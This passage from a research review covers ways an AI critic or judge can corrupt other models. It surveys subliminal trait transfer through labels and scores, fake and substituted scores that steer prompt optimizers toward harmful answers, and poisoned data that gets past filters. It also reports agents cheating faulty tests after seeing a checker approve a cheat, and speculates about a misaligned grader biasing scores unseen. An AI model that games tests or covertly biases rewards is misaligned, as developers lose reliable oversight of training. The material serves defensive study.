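None of these defences checked the rewards, where the attack was easiest to see. The grader's instructions openly included scoring praise of the target, and its score was separate from the other two. Anyone who read the instructions or plotted the three scores would have found the concealed aim. Draganov and colleagues used separate graders to show that some set of rewards can teach both aims at once. They did not test whether a grader's purpose could be hidden.

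An employee who edits a grader's instructions would leave similar evidence. A misaligned model might leave much less, because its instructions could contain no concealed aim and it could let its own preference affect a single overall score. No model in the experiment had such an aim of its own, so the results don't show whether a misaligned model could score this way throughout a training run, or would try to.

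A developer could look for changes in what the student writes, even without access to the separate scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the six runs where a planted preference had taken hold. The agent was not told what the preference was, but it detected the problem in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 training steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. A single answer that praises Britain looks harmless, and the pattern shows only when someone compares answers from early and late in training. This comparison would not reveal a trait with no visible connection to the answers being scored.

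## Hidden traits that pass through a judge's labels and scores

Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning, where a trait passes through seemingly unrelated data, in 2025. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest, and the student came to prefer owls too. The same happened when the data was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

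In that experiment, the teacher wrote everything the student learned from. A critic has much less influence, because it only labels or scores what the student has written. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a hidden trait can still pass from critic to student.

### How unrelated text can carry a trait

An instruction to love owls slightly changes the probability of everything a teacher model writes, including numbers. If the student is a copy of the same model, the easiest way for it to reproduce those numbers may be to make the same internal change, which would also give it the love of owls. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical argument that, under certain conditions, training a student on the outputs of a teacher that started from the same weights moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

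In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students of 4 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 number sequences from teachers built on the same models. The instruction that gave the teacher its trait shifted its internal activations mainly in one direction, called a *steering vector*, and training shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed on. Some traits never transferred, and in four of these cases, adding the vector to the original model did not change its preferences either.

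Other explanations concern where in the text the signal lies. One is that it lies in number tokens whose probability rises together with that of an animal's name. Another is that it lies in *divergence tokens*, the few places where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that number frequencies alone can carry some of the signal. When they replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used, students with 160 million parameters still showed 40–92% of the original transfer. Students from a family of models with about 1 billion parameters showed only 5–36%, so the carrier may differ between models.

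### Labels from a judge that loves cats

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 2.5 7B as both judge and student. The student, which had no assigned preference, wrote five different continuations of each number sequence. They instructed the judge to love cats, lions or pandas, and calculated how much those instructions raised the probability it gave each continuation. They labelled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

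They then trained the student on these labels, either with DPO on up to 30,000 pairs or by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 preferred continuations. They trained a second student with the labels reversed. If the labels carry the trait, the first student should show a stronger preference for the animal than the second. The table shows how often it did across 50 multiple-choice questions about favourite animals. If the labels had no effect, the figures would be around 50%.

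| How the judge chose | Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in likelihood | Fine-tuning | 70% | 96% | 84% |
| Change in likelihood | DPO | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Direct choice, preference from instructions | DPO | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Direct choice, preference from fine-tuning and instructions | DPO | 2% | 84% | 62% |
| Direct choice, preference from fine-tuning | DPO | 0% | 58% | 70% |

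The first two rows show that labels on plain numbers can shift a student's preferences, but only in which direction, not how large the shift is, because a tiny difference in probability counts as much as a large one. The judge had more influence than the single bit per label that Magistrali and colleagues describe, because choosing the best and worst of five continuations allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits.

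In a second round, the trained students wrote new continuations for the judge to label. The gap between the two students grew by 42–65% with fine-tuning but shrank by 28–87% with DPO. A hidden trait therefore doesn't always build up over rounds as the constant bonus did in the earlier calculation. The paper's abstract mentions only the increase with fine-tuning.

The other three rows come from a more realistic judge, which saw two continuations and had to say which better matched its inner preferences. When its preference came only from instructions, the labels did not pass it on, which Magistrali and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But the figures for cats and lions are well below 50%, so the student trained on reversed labels ended up liking the animal more. Both students also liked it more than a control student did, so something in the training raised the preference, but not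 in the direction the labels pointed. Judges fine-tuned to love the animal passed on some of the preference for lions and pandas, but none for cats.

### Scores from a judge that loves elephants

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi tested scores instead of labels, using GRPO. The students were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and the judge was a copy of the student's original model. Instructions or fine-tuning gave the judge a favourite animal. The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers with two decimal places. Its reward was the judge's *log-likelihood* for the list, a measure of the probability the judge assigned to it. A list that contained either animal's name or broke the format got the lowest score in its group.

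Such training can change a student's liking for an animal by accident, because the student also learns the format and drifts towards typical-looking lists. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs that had the same starting weights and prompts but different judges. One judge might love elephants and the other tigers. For each student they measured a *preference margin*, the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 questions. Transfer, S, is half the difference between the two students' changes:

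S = ½ × (change in margin with elephant judge − change in margin with tiger judge)

The table gives four examples, each averaged over eight pairs of students. A positive change is a move towards the first animal.

| Student, text and animals | Judge loves first animal | Judge loves second animal | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, words, sloth–lemur (fine-tuned judges) | +0.050 | −0.097 | +0.073 |
| Llama, numbers, sloth–lemur (instructed judges) | −0.595 | −0.772 | +0.089 |
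| Qwen, words, elephant–tiger (instructed judges) | +0.312 | +0.263 | +0.024 |
| Llama, numbers, elephant–tiger (instructed judges) | +0.789 | +0.875 | −0.043 |

In the second row, the student whose judge loved sloths moved strongly towards lemurs. This counts as transfer because the other student moved even further towards them. A developer who trained only the sloth-loving judge's student would conclude that the judge preferred lemurs. A positive S therefore means that the judge's favorite animal affected the student's preferences, but the student may not like that animal more than it did before.

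The experiment combined two student models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals, for 48 settings in total. Two settings dropped out because too few of the student's lists were valid. Each of the other 46 had between 8 and 28 pairs of students. Transfer was significant in 17 of them at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so about one of the 17 is probably a false alarm. In all 17, the transfer was toward the judge's preference, and in six of them the student wrote only numbers.

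The effects were small. S averaged 0.035 across these 17 settings and one borderline case, so the ratio between the two names' probabilities differed between paired students by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07. If one student were evenly split between the two animals, the other would choose the judge's animal about 52% of the time. Random variation between pairs was about as large as the effect, so an attacker who trained a single student could easily see no effect or the opposite of the intended one.

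These figures may be too low. In eight settings where Kim and Choi stored the student's weights more precisely, transfer was 1.3 to 5 times as large. But longer training did not increase transfer in the one setting where they tried it. S peaked at about 0.10 near step 48 and had fallen to 0.02 by step 160.

The students' answers also rarely showed transfer. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings, and the share naming the judge's animal rose noticeably in two, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither rise is significant after correction for the number of tests. One reason is that training may make one form of a name more likely without affecting another. For example, it may raise the probability of lower-case "sloth" but not of the capitalised "Sloth" that would begin a student's answer.

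### Why a trait gets through in some settings and not others

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages. The trait must show up in the judge's scores (*emission*). Those scores must favour texts that move the student's preference towards the trait (*absorption*). The effect must then accumulate over training (*transfer*) and appear in the student's answers (*behaviour*).

A simplified account of one training step shows how the first two stages combine. GRPO pushes the student towards each text *c* in proportion to the text's advantage. Let k(c) be how much a small push towards *c* raises the preference margin. The margin then changes by roughly the learning rate, η, times the sum of advantage × k(c) over all the texts. Each of the two judges produces its own advantages, and d(c) is half the difference between them. So the first step gives

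change in S ≈ η × sum of d(c) × k(c)

Nearly everything the two judges agree on cancels out of d. Since d averages zero within each group of texts, the sum is proportional to the covariance of d and k. The trait passes on only if the elephant judge gives higher scores than the tiger judge to the texts that make this student like elephants more. If the elephant judge gives its extra points equally to texts with positive and negative k, the effects cancel.

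The judges' scores depended measurably on their favourite animal in 45 of the 46 settings. With invented words, a judge gave slightly higher scores to lists that used letters from its animal's name. With numbers, a judge slightly favoured larger or smaller ones, depending on its animal. A filter for animal names would catch neither pattern. The leak was more obvious in one setting, where the student wrote words such as "squishy" and "slithery" and the judge that loved slugs favoured them. The other results still hold when that setting is excluded.

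Absorption, the correlation between d and k, varied much more, from −0.47 to +0.42. When the Llama student wrote numbers for an instructed judge, absorption was strongly negative for three pairs of animals and strongly positive for one. The sign depended partly on which of the two names the student already assigned a lower probability, which is unrelated to the judge's aim. In 35 settings where Kim and Choi could average over eight versions of each judge, absorption correlated with transfer at 0.49.

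Training changes what the student writes and how each text affects it, so the formula stops working after the first few steps if k stays fixed at its starting values. Over the whole run, it predicted the direction of transfer in 55 of 102 pairs of students, little better than chance. When Kim and Choi recalculated the preference margin's gradient at saved points during training and used the student's actual weight changes, they got the direction right in 59 of 60 intervals. Their account therefore explains how a trait is passed on but cannot predict the outcome of a run.

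They also tested the cause directly, in two settings with eight pairs of students each. They split the reward into a part the two judges shared and a part that differed, then trained both students in each pair on the shared part alone. S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. This drop is expected, since two students with identical rewards should differ only by chance. But the students still changed as much overall as before and learned the format equally well. The part that carried the trait made up only a few percent of the reward's variation, so a developer watching the total reward would hardly notice whether it was there.

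### Love, hate and a passing mention

Much of the transfer apparently comes from simply naming the animal in the judge's instructions. In six settings, Kim and Choi replaced the instruction to love the animal with one to hate it, or with a statement that the judge had read about it. The love instruction produced transfer in five settings, the hate instruction in three and the neutral statement in two. In each of these cases the student moved towards the animal, relative to its pair, even when the judge was told to hate it.

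To isolate the effect of the judge's attitude, the researchers gave both judges instructions that named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked. Emission fell to a fifth or less of its earlier level. In the two Llama settings where they trained students with these judges, average transfer was 0.018 and not quite statistically significant. Judges fine-tuned on comparisons that named both animals had the intended preferences, but their students did not acquire them.

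This makes the channel a poor tool for an attacker. Someone who plants a preference in a judge cannot tell from the preference alone whether it will shift the student, or in which direction. The insider in Draganov and colleagues' experiment got much larger effects by openly rewarding praise of the target. The channel matters more as a way for a critic to pass on traits that nobody meant it to have.

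### A likelihood is not a verdict

Kim and Choi's judge used the probability it assigned to the student's text as the reward, rather than applying a rubric or writing down a score. The part of the reward that the two judges shared correlated at 0.98 or more with the student's own probabilities, so in effect the judge mostly rewarded lists that looked typical. Some training methods use such likelihoods as rewards, and the results apply most directly to them.

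The effect of written scores is less clear. When Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with ranks, transfer was about the same, so the exact size of the scores is not essential. But the judge still had to put all eight texts in order. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 would leave many texts tied, which could hide most of a preference this faint. The closest evidence is Magistrali and colleagues' direct-choice judge, whose labels did not pass on a preference that came only from its instructions.

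The KL penalty offers little protection against the likelihood version. When Qwen students wrote numbers for instructed judges, the final KL divergence averaged only 0.09, yet one of the six settings still showed significant transfer. Kim and Choi also tried subtracting the original model's likelihood from the reward in one setting, and it didn't stop the effect.

### Judges from other model families

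Subliminal learning usually works best when teacher and student come from the same model. To test whether this also holds for judges, Kim and Choi repeated all 46 settings, but with Qwen judging the Llama student and Llama judging the Qwen student. The judges' scores still depended on their favourite animal in 45 of the 46 settings, but transfer met the criterion in none. The precision-weighted average of S fell from 0.016 to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

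They also tried two judges with 8 billion parameters, one from each family, in eight settings where transfer had worked. None of the 16 combinations met the criterion. Even the larger judge from the student's own family failed, so a shared family is not a close enough match. But each combination had only eight pairs of students, too few to rule out a small effect. Choosing settings where the original judges had succeeded also makes the contrast look larger than it probably is.

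The covariance explains the failure. Each judge favours texts that would shift its own model's preferences, and those texts mostly differ between models. When the student's own judge and any other judge scored the same texts, the parts of their scores that depended on the animal correlated at no more than 0.12. Most of the overlap came from spelling, because every judge favours the letters in its animal's name.

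A teacher can cross this barrier more easily than a judge can. A teacher that supplies thousands of probabilities at every token gives the student far more information than a judge that supplies one score per answer. Tang and colleagues trained students on text the students had written, with the teacher supplying the probabilities of every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 combinations, including some from different families. With number sequences, students also picked up preferences from teachers with a different architecture, though much less reliably. The student showed a stronger preference for the animal than every control student did in 14% of those runs, compared with 97% when student and teacher came from the same model. Among these successful runs, the median gain in the animal's probability was 2.5 percentage points with different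 architectures and 35 with the same model.

A critic can also influence unrelated models by selecting their training data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter critic instructed to be either sycophantic or misaligned. They calculated how much the instructions strengthened its preference for the better-rated answer in each of 740,000 answer pairs from a public dataset. They then used DPO to train five students on the 25,000 pairs with the largest increases. Four of the students were unrelated to the critic and 7 to 8 times its size.

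The students became more sycophantic or misaligned than students trained on randomly chosen pairs. The selected pairs looked unrelated to the trait. Their labels were unchanged, so this is another form of clean-label poisoning. The pairs contain ordinary language on many subjects, which may give different models more in common to learn from than invented words do. *Phantom Transfer* also showed that preferences can pass between model families through ordinary text. Using a critic from another family therefore makes hidden transfer less likely but does not rule it out.

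The trait may also remain in the data when a student fails to learn it. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that best explained a set of training data and recovered the teacher's trait from number sequences that had barely changed the student. When they added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the part of the model that represents individual tokens, some of these students learned the trait. Data that has no visible effect with one training method may therefore still be harmful with another.

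### Rude and harsh judges

Animal preferences are harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that a developer would care about. In the instructions, they told the judge that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told the paired judge that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi tested 12 settings with 40 pairs of students each, and the judge was again a copy of the student's original model.

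After 80 steps, transfer was significant in six settings. The student moved towards the judge's trait in four of them and away from it in the other two. In one of those two, the student first moved towards its persuasive judge and then, by step 64, away from it. The strongest result was for a Qwen student whose harsh judge scored invented words.

Kim and Choi used each student's probabilities to work out which description of its own style it would choose. These choices shifted in the same direction as the judge in three settings, all with Qwen, by at most one percentage point. In two other settings they shifted in the opposite direction, by up to 0.8 points. The paper's conclusion that undesirable dispositions "reach the student's answers" refers to these descriptions of the student's own manner. The experiment did not test whether the students were ruder to users.

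### Testing a judge before training

Kim and Choi propose a check that a developer could run before training. The developer samples texts from the untrained student and has the judge score each one twice, once when told to have a disposition such as rudeness and once when told to have the opposite. The difference between the two scores gives the emission. Comparing that difference with how each text would change the student gives the absorption. The developer also checks whether the student already gives one answer so consistently that it has little room to change.

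In the 12 settings with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the check worked well for the start of training. The three settings with the weakest or most negative absorption showed no transfer at any point, and in the other nine, the student first moved in the predicted direction. But by step 80, absorption was only weakly correlated with the result (0.14), and it did not predict the two reversals. For the animal settings, Kim and Choi used absorption to predict where transfer would be significant. They were right 57% of the time, whereas always predicting "no" would have been right 61% of the time.

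A more basic limit is that the developer gives the judge the disposition for the test. The test therefore measures what this judge could pass on to this student if it had that disposition, not whether a judge already has a hidden one. It covers only dispositions that someone thought to name, and it requires access to the judge's likelihoods.

A warning would also be hard to act on. Kim and Choi suggest rewording the judge's instructions or using a differently fine-tuned copy of the judge. But when they compared the wordings with the highest and lowest absorption for 12 pairs of animals, the wording with the highest absorption produced more transfer for only three pairs, so a developer who chose the wording with the lowest absorption would have had no reason to expect a safer student.

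## False feedback that steers a model without training it

A critic can also steer a model whose weights never change. Some loops use the critic's feedback to rewrite the model's instructions or revise a single answer. False feedback can then take effect within a few rounds instead of hundreds of training steps. The damage is easier to undo, because a developer can restore the old instructions or discard the answer.

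### Scores that rewrite a system prompt

A *system prompt* is the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Tools called prompt optimizers improve it automatically. The model answers a batch of queries, a critic scores the answers, and a second model, often a copy of the first, reads the results and writes a better prompt. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do to this loop.

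GPT-4.1 answered the queries and also rewrote the prompt, using an optimizer called TextGrad. Most runs took 50 steps, each with 10 harmful requests from HarmBench. The usual critic was QRM-Gemma-2-27B, an open reward model with 27 billion parameters, and the optimizer's task was to raise the helpfulness score this critic gave. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's size, but it is probably a much stronger model than the critic.

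Attack success (ASR) was the share of 300 other HarmBench requests that the model answered harmfully, according to a 13-billion-parameter classifier and some fixed rules. Zhao and colleagues report the worst step of each run:

rise = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

They chose the worst step because there is no standard length for such a run, so a developer might stop at any point.

| Run | Start | Worst step | Rise (points) |
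|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, helpfulness score | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| Harmful queries, correctness score | 8% | 27% | 18 |
| Substituted scores | 7% | 54% | 48 |
| Substituted scores, GPT-5.1 | 1% | 24% | 24 |
| Fake scores in the queries | 7% | 30% | 23 |
| Fake scores, correctness score | 8% | 56% | 48 |
| Fake scores, 10% harmful queries | 8% | 18% | 10 |
| Fake scores, boundaries marked | 7% | 15% | 7 |

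(Some rises differ from the other columns by a point because of rounding.)

Harmful queries alone made the model slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimizer added instructions to refuse such requests, even though its only task was to raise helpfulness. This protection depended on which score served as the critic. When the optimizer used the same reward model's correctness score instead, attack success rose by 18 points even with untampered scores.

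In the strongest attack, the optimizer still had instructions to maximize helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harmfulness. At the worst step, the model answered 54% of the test requests harmfully. The optimizer saw only 10 scores per step, or 500 in the whole run. A weak critic can have this much influence because it only has to supply scores. The stronger model infers what kind of response scores well and writes a prompt that produces more of them.

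The other attack needs no access to the critic. The attacker puts a fake score in the text of each query, high for queries likely to get a harmful answer and low for the rest. GPT-4.1 evidently treated some of these scores as real feedback. Combined with the correctness score, the fake scores did about as much damage as full control of the real ones.

The defence marks where each query begins and ends, so the optimizer can identify the fake score as part of the query. This reduced the rise in attack success from 23 points to 7 and returned the average helpfulness score to its no-attack level. Without fake scores, attack success fell by 2 points, so the defence removed about two-thirds of the attack's effect. It would not help against substituted scores, which appear where genuine feedback normally goes.

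With 10% harmful queries, it is unclear how much of the 10-point rise the attack caused. Zhao and colleagues compare it with the 2-point fall in the first run, but that run used only harmful queries, which led the optimizer to add safety instructions. They did not test the mostly harmless queries without fake scores.

The worst step can also differ greatly from the average. In the run with substituted scores, the harm score averaged 0.18. When Zhao and colleagues repeated this attack with a different optimizer, Trace, the average was 0.08, the same as at the start, although attack success reached 53% at the worst step. They ran each experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

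Reviewers can read a system prompt, unlike altered weights. The worst prompt produced with the substituted scores included an instruction to ignore the model's safety rules, which a reviewer would notice at once. The worst prompt produced with the fake scores mentioned minimizing refusals, which could pass for ordinary advice on being helpful.

Poisoned prompts can also spread between organisations. In collaborative prompt optimization, participants improve a prompt on their own data and a server merges their versions. Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026) showed in *CPInj* that malicious participants could corrupt the merged prompt and lower accuracy for everyone who used it. Four existing defences did not reliably restore accuracy, and the paper's new defence helped only partly.

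### False criticism of a single answer

Feedback can also go directly to the model that wrote an answer. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) asked five models 1,000 questions each about cause and effect, without training any of them. After each answer, they presented an authoritative but false claim about the cause and let the model answer again. They then gave it a structured critique that pointed out weaknesses in the reasoning, such as an overlooked common cause.

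| Model | First answer | After false claim | After critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.4% | 83.6% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

The false claim lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 points. The critique recovered more than half of the loss for every model, and all of it for Llama. But the experiment did not include a neutral follow-up for comparison, and asking a model to reconsider can itself lower accuracy. In another test, GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its correct answers when asked whether it was sure.

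The harm seems to come mainly from telling the model it is wrong. When Chang and Geng criticised the reasoning of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 without saying the answer was incorrect, neither model gave up a correct answer in about 300 tests. When the critique did say so, the models gave up 10–31% of their correct answers. Tone mattered less. Switching from a polite to an authoritative critic changed the number of correct answers by between −16 and +6 per 1,000, depending on the model.

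*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a study of chemistry models, compared telling a model that it was wrong, whether or not it was, with neutrally asking it to review its answer. Relative to the neutral request, telling the model it was wrong lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points at the first stage of training and by 8.7 to 9.2 points after preference optimization. The models abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones.

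These figures show how little skill a harmful critic needs. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *c* the share of correct answers that the model abandons when told it is wrong, and *r* the share of wrong answers that it repairs. A critic that rejects everything changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × r − a × c

With *r* at 6% and *c* between 22% and 32%, any model that is right more than about a fifth of the time would lose accuracy. A model that is right half the time would lose 8 to 13 points. A poisoned critic that rejected only that model's correct answers would lower its accuracy by 11 to 16 points, while an honest critic that rejected only its wrong answers would raise it by 3.

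### Does resistance to feedback protect a model?

Models often fail to use correct feedback, which might suggest that they would ignore false feedback too. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 on nine kinds of task. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, had the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. It explained each mistake without revealing the answer. The models had up to ten rounds to correct themselves.

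Accuracy mostly stopped improving after two to four rounds and stayed below what the feedback should have made possible. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15–25% short. Jiang and colleagues attributed 63–100% of the two Claude models' remaining errors, depending on the task, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained this failure.

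But Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong answers, so their results do not show how the models would respond to false criticism of correct ones. The chemistry models repaired few wrong answers and gave up many correct ones. Similarly, when Chang and Geng asked GPT-5.2 whether it was sure, it corrected about 25% of its wrong answers and abandoned 20% of its correct ones, so it was only slightly more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one.

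To benefit from accurate criticism, a model has to find the right answer, which may be beyond its ability, whereas false criticism does harm if the model switches from the right answer to almost any other. Some apparent resistance to feedback may therefore be an inability to find the right answer, which doesn't protect the model from false criticism. Jiang and colleagues did find some real stubbornness, though, as models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options on multiple-choice questions.

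Newer models also seem to use feedback better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers and asked models to improve them. Gemini-3-Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. Models still vary widely. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models up to five attempts at each problem, with feedback after every failure. On one coding test, this widened the gap between the best and worst model from 11 points to 52. Some models resubmitted the same answer, and others fixed one fault but broke something that had worked.

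A developer might try to catch bad revisions by asking a judge to compare the answers before and after. The results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is unreliable when the error is subtle. In 205 cases, Gemini-3-Flash fixed a planted error only when it received feedback. The judge, the stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro, preferred the corrected answer in only 54.6% of them. A judge that misses the correction of an error could also miss an error introduced by false criticism. If the developer then trains on the revised answers, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI, the error can enter the weights.

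### When a checker approves a cheat

Feedback meant for one model can also influence others that see it. AI agents (models that use tools and work through tasks with little supervision) often share a record of their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when this record contains a cheat that a checker has approved. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents' weights stayed fixed.

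The agents were given programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code designed to pass it, which the instructions forbade. In most experiments the critic was a simple program that labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The faulty test made this critic reject honest work and approve cheating, even though nobody had poisoned it.

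Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect, because the cheats in that experiment came from teammates working on the same problem. Agents were more likely to see a cheat on problems where cheating was easy or tempting. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

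| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single wrong approval was enough to make most agents cheat. But gpt-5.6-luna already cheated 44% of the time without seeing one. A likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. In a separate test, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included this sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

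Approval explained only part of the record's influence, because the record also showed agents how to cheat. In one experiment without labels or the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents still copied the cheat. In another, 96% of agents copied it when the record labelled it as accepted, and 68% did when a line was added about an audit reversing that decision.

Agents that share a record can copy each other's discoveries. This gives a poisoned checker an advantage it lacks in reinforcement learning, where a student must discover a behaviour before the critic can reward it. A checker with a hidden aim could approve a single submission that served that aim and leave the other agents to copy it. Vaid did not test such a checker, and the agents might be less willing to copy something more harmful than a programming shortcut.

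Rejecting the cheat did not fully stop the cheating. When another copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Removing rejected work from the record might help more, but Vaid leaves this to future research. Warnings from honest agents worked best before the checker had approved anything. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one that the checker had accepted. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

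The influence lasted mainly while the agent could still see the earlier conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% if they had not. Among fresh agents given only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting each task with a fresh agent and an empty record would therefore remove most of the effect, unless the developer had already used the accepted work as training data.

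## Poison that survives filtering, distillation and further training

Replacing a poisoned critic does not remove what a student has already learned from data the critic wrote, selected or approved. Developers screen data before training, often with another model, and hope that later clean training will remove whatever the screening missed. Both safeguards can fail, and in some experiments clean data or clean training made the poison more effective.

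### A preference hidden in ordinary answers

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) tested data filters much more severely than the earlier insider experiment had. The researchers told a teacher model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to be brief and to love one of four targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The teacher then answered the 52,000 general prompts in Alpaca.

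The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the target, such as "Parliament" for the UK. They also had GPT-5.1-mini rate each answer three times for favour towards the target, and discarded it if any rating was above zero. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, one in the UK dataset converts a temperature to Fahrenheit.

They fine-tuned four students on these answers: Gemma-3-12B, OLMo-2-13B, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. To measure attack success, they asked 50 questions about the student's favourite religion, country or similar, and calculated the share it answered with the target. Students trained on a neutral teacher's brief answers almost never named the target. GPT-4.1 trained on Gemma's answers named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the UK 50% and Stalin 33%, even after the researchers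 had removed a random tenth of the data.

Kim and Choi's judges did not pass a trait on to students from another model family, but the judges only scored answers and did not write them. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, which could let a student pick up a preference from another model's phrasing.

According to the paper's abstract, the attack works whatever the teacher, student or target, but its strength varied widely. After training on Gemma's answers, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%. For the newer Gemma-4-12B, the figures were 6% and 38%. GPT-4.1 did not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because its safety training kept it from adopting the role. An attacker who can fine-tune the teacher may avoid that problem. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*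 (2026), fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples of subtly dangerous sports advice made safety-trained teachers more willing to write biased text but left them broadly capable.

### What the filters missed

Draganov and colleagues count 11 defences, including a control that removes a tenth of the data at random. The table shows attack success on GPT-4.1 mini after that control and four of the other defences, with Gemma as the teacher.

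| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, tuned to the poison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The word-frequency filters and the judges removed less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same share as they removed from clean data. Telling the judge the target and the method raised the share of poisoned answers it caught only slightly, from 0.1–1.2% to 1.4–5.8%, depending on the target. The filters did work against an ordinary backdoor that relied on a conspicuous word, catching every example. Four other filters, which compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning, also failed to catch the poisoned answers.

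Paraphrasing cut average attack success from 60% to 33% on GPT-4.1 mini and from 57% to 39% on GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which understates them. Attack success appeared to rise for the UK on GPT-4.1 mini, but that could be chance, since each figure comes from only 50 questions. Even after paraphrasing, a student that names the planted favourite a third of the time is badly compromised. GPT-5.1-mini had rewritten every answer, so the attack evidently doesn't depend on exact wording.

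The classifier stopped the Stalin attack and roughly halved the one for Catholicism. It was a 4-billion-parameter model trained on samples of the poison for the same four targets, which a real developer would not have. Even with those samples, it correctly identified the source of an answer only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five possible sources.

### Conditions that weakened the attack

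In most of these experiments, the poisoned teacher wrote all of the training data. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned answers, not their number. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers as with 4,000 and 6,000. A developer could therefore weaken this attack by adding clean data, but that did not work against Guo and colleagues' 200 poisoned mathematics prompts.

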